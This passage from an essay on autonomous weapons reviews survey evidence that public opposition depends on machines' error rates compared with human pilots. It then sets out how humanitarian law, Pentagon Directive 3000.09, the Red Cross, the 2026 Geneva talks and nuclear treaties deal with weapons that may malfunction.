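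Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, which campaigners had cited as a legal ground for a ban. The clause dates from 1899 and appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases that no treaty covers.

Charli Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found 55% of Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, disagreed with Horowitz in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that he had told people about the weapons' possible advantages but never about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also thought he had measured when people set their conscience aside rather than what they believed was right. Horowitz replied that few people have settled views on the subject, and that politicians will frame it for them in any real debate.

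Horowitz was right that opinions change, but as Carpenter pointed out, he left out the most relevant condition. In her survey, people explained their views in their own words, and opponents most often wrote that machines can't match human judgement of a situation, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. That objection is mainly about performance, whereas the most popular reason in the Ipsos poll was a moral one written by the pollsters.

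In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka then varied the risk of error directly. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a drone whose pilot chose the target or one whose computer chose it. All participants read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Four of the five groups also received figures, supposedly from past operations, on how often this happened.

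The researchers report that 7% of the group without figures preferred the autonomous drone, and they compare the other groups by odds ratios. Odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not, so 7% corresponds to odds of about 0.075. Multiplying by the reported ratios gives approximate shares for the other groups:

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
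|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| Same risk with either drone | about 13% |
| Modestly higher risk with the piloted drone | about 60% |
| Much higher risk with the piloted drone | about 65% |

Almost nine in ten of those who read that the risks were equal chose the human pilot, though they should have had no preference if they cared only about errors. For many of them the preference was weak, because a modest difference in risk reversed it. About a third still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. Some of that third may object to machine killing as such, and others may not have believed the figures.

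People seem to assume that machines make more mistakes than humans. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% chance of misidentifying its target and the piloted drone 37%. This helps explain why so few people chose the autonomous drone when they were given no figures.

Responsibility mattered less to respondents than philosophers might expect. The fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not noticeably increase support. Only 8 of the 216 people who received no figures mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. In another survey, most people agreed that it would be harder to hold someone accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

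Rosendorf and colleagues also found that people who were more concerned about human dignity tended to prefer the pilot, but this link disappeared when the autonomous drone was safer. In the survey on responsibility, 71% of respondents saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a computer program and by a remote pilot, though 41% thought killing by the program was less ethical.

Participants in the experiment had to choose one of the drones, so someone who thought both attacks were wrong still counted as preferring one. They also received exact error rates, so the experiment measured only what people would accept if they had trustworthy figures.

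Similar experiments in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China suggest that this reaction is not limited to Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

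*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found strong moral convictions about autonomous weapons in two American surveys, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Malfunction therefore appears to be a strong but conditional objection for most people. They would reject an autonomous weapon that made more mistakes than a human, but many would accept one that made fewer.

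### How the law treats a weapon that may fail

International humanitarian law has no general rule against weapons that sometimes malfunction. Additional Protocol I of 1977 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A contagious virus is an example of the second kind because it spreads from soldiers to civilians. Governments widely treat this ban as binding on every state, including those that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

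A weapon can fail the first test without malfunctioning. In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired unguided Orkan rockets at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away, near the rockets' maximum range, and killed at least seven people. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2007 that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that distance. The judges looked at how such rockets normally perform, so whether any had been faulty did not matter.

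The law sets no error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. In 2011, trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried to set a numerical limit for artillery, treating shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeals judges rejected the limit the next year because the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it.

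Commanders also must take feasible precautions and call off an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm to civilians. These duties depend on what a commander could reasonably know at the time. If a well-tested missile veers into a school because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, the commander has probably not broken the law. But if one missile in three had veered off course in earlier attacks and the commander fired another near a school anyway, the attack could well be unlawful.

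Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, reviewers should consider the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. For an autonomous drone, they would want to know how often and in what conditions it attacks the wrong target, but would not have to prove that it never will. The weakness of this system is that each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results.

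States have agreed on specific protections against malfunction for some weapons. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines forbids anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose. This is an early rule about the failure of a weapon that no longer has a human operator.

A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. An army that scattered 100,000 could therefore leave up to 100 live mines behind and still comply. Many states found these limits inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines entirely in 1997, as many later did with most cluster munitions, in both cases after seeing the harm the weapons did.

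Some lawyers argue that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges such objections. The rules on targeting mostly concern what an attacker does and could foresee, so a machine's lack of compassion matters legally only if it makes unlawful attacks more likely.

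### The Pentagon and the Red Cross

The American rules follow the same approach. When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, it kept the directive's aim of minimising failures. The directive's definitions were still under discussion in 2026, when Tan argued that they did not need an overhaul.

The 2023 version requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and retesting after software changes. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

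The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so these officials decide how much risk is acceptable. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Such a waiver is most likely in wartime, when testers have the least time to find faults.

In August 2026 the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated the call for a treaty against unpredictable autonomous weapons. The Red Cross considers a weapon unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. This standard does not require that a weapon never fail. A shell with a known dud rate of 2% is fairly predictable, for example, while a drone that kept learning after its release might make few mistakes and still be unpredictable, because nobody could say where the next one would happen.

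Unlike the malfunction argument, the Red Cross position allows weapons with a small, well-understood risk of failure. But the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if they worked perfectly. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on where, when and against what kinds of target armies may use them.

The Pentagon would presumably reject many of the weapons that the Red Cross calls unpredictable, because they would do badly in the Pentagon's tests. The main disagreement is over who has the final say. Under the Pentagon's directive, American officials judge their own weapons and can change the rules. A treaty would bind them even when they thought an unpredictable weapon was worth the risk.

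### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. They met in Geneva that November for the five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

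Early on 21 November, countries at a UN conference agreed on a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the text uses a weaker one. The conference did not decide what the instrument will prohibit. Its president said the talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to ban and which they can only regulate.

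Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Support looks even wider in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

Supporters argued mainly that time was running out. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Campaigners pointed out that armies were already using such weapons, as Russia probably did in the Zaporizhzhia strike. CNA attributes the United States' and Russia's resistance to their wish for more freedom to develop the weapons.

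In earlier rounds of talks, both governments had argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. This is partly right, since the law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim, but it leaves each government to judge its own weapons in private. The United States had also argued, in a paper it submitted in 2018, that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. That claim can't be checked without error rates from real use.

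The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Any recommendations the experts make by 2028 will need consensus among states to be adopted, so the countries that blocked negotiations this time can block them again.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further with nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017, forbids its members to develop, produce, possess, use or threaten to use these weapons. Its preamble mentions the risk of a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design". More than 70 states have joined, but none that has nuclear weapons.

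The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes closer than any other international law to the conclusion of the malfunction argument, because it bans building a weapon and gives accidents as one of the reasons. Its drafters, like Pope Francis a few months later, also cited the catastrophic effects of any use.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. On the day of the vote to adopt it, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They said the treaty ignored the realities of international security and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. NATO rejects the treaty for similar reasons.

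The older law is less clear. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law. But it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges were considering deliberate use, and their opinion doesn't settle how much risk of an accident a government may take by keeping the weapons.

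Nuclear powers have usually treated accidents as a danger to reduce. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use and to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation.

Some nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of launches. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

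The American promise is the most useful of these against false alarms, because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the launch order. If a promise covered only the order, a leader could keep it and still attack because software had exaggerated a threat, since a person would have made the decision. The promises do not cover a warhead that detonates by accident in storage, and no treaty allows inspectors to check whether any of these governments is keeping its promise.
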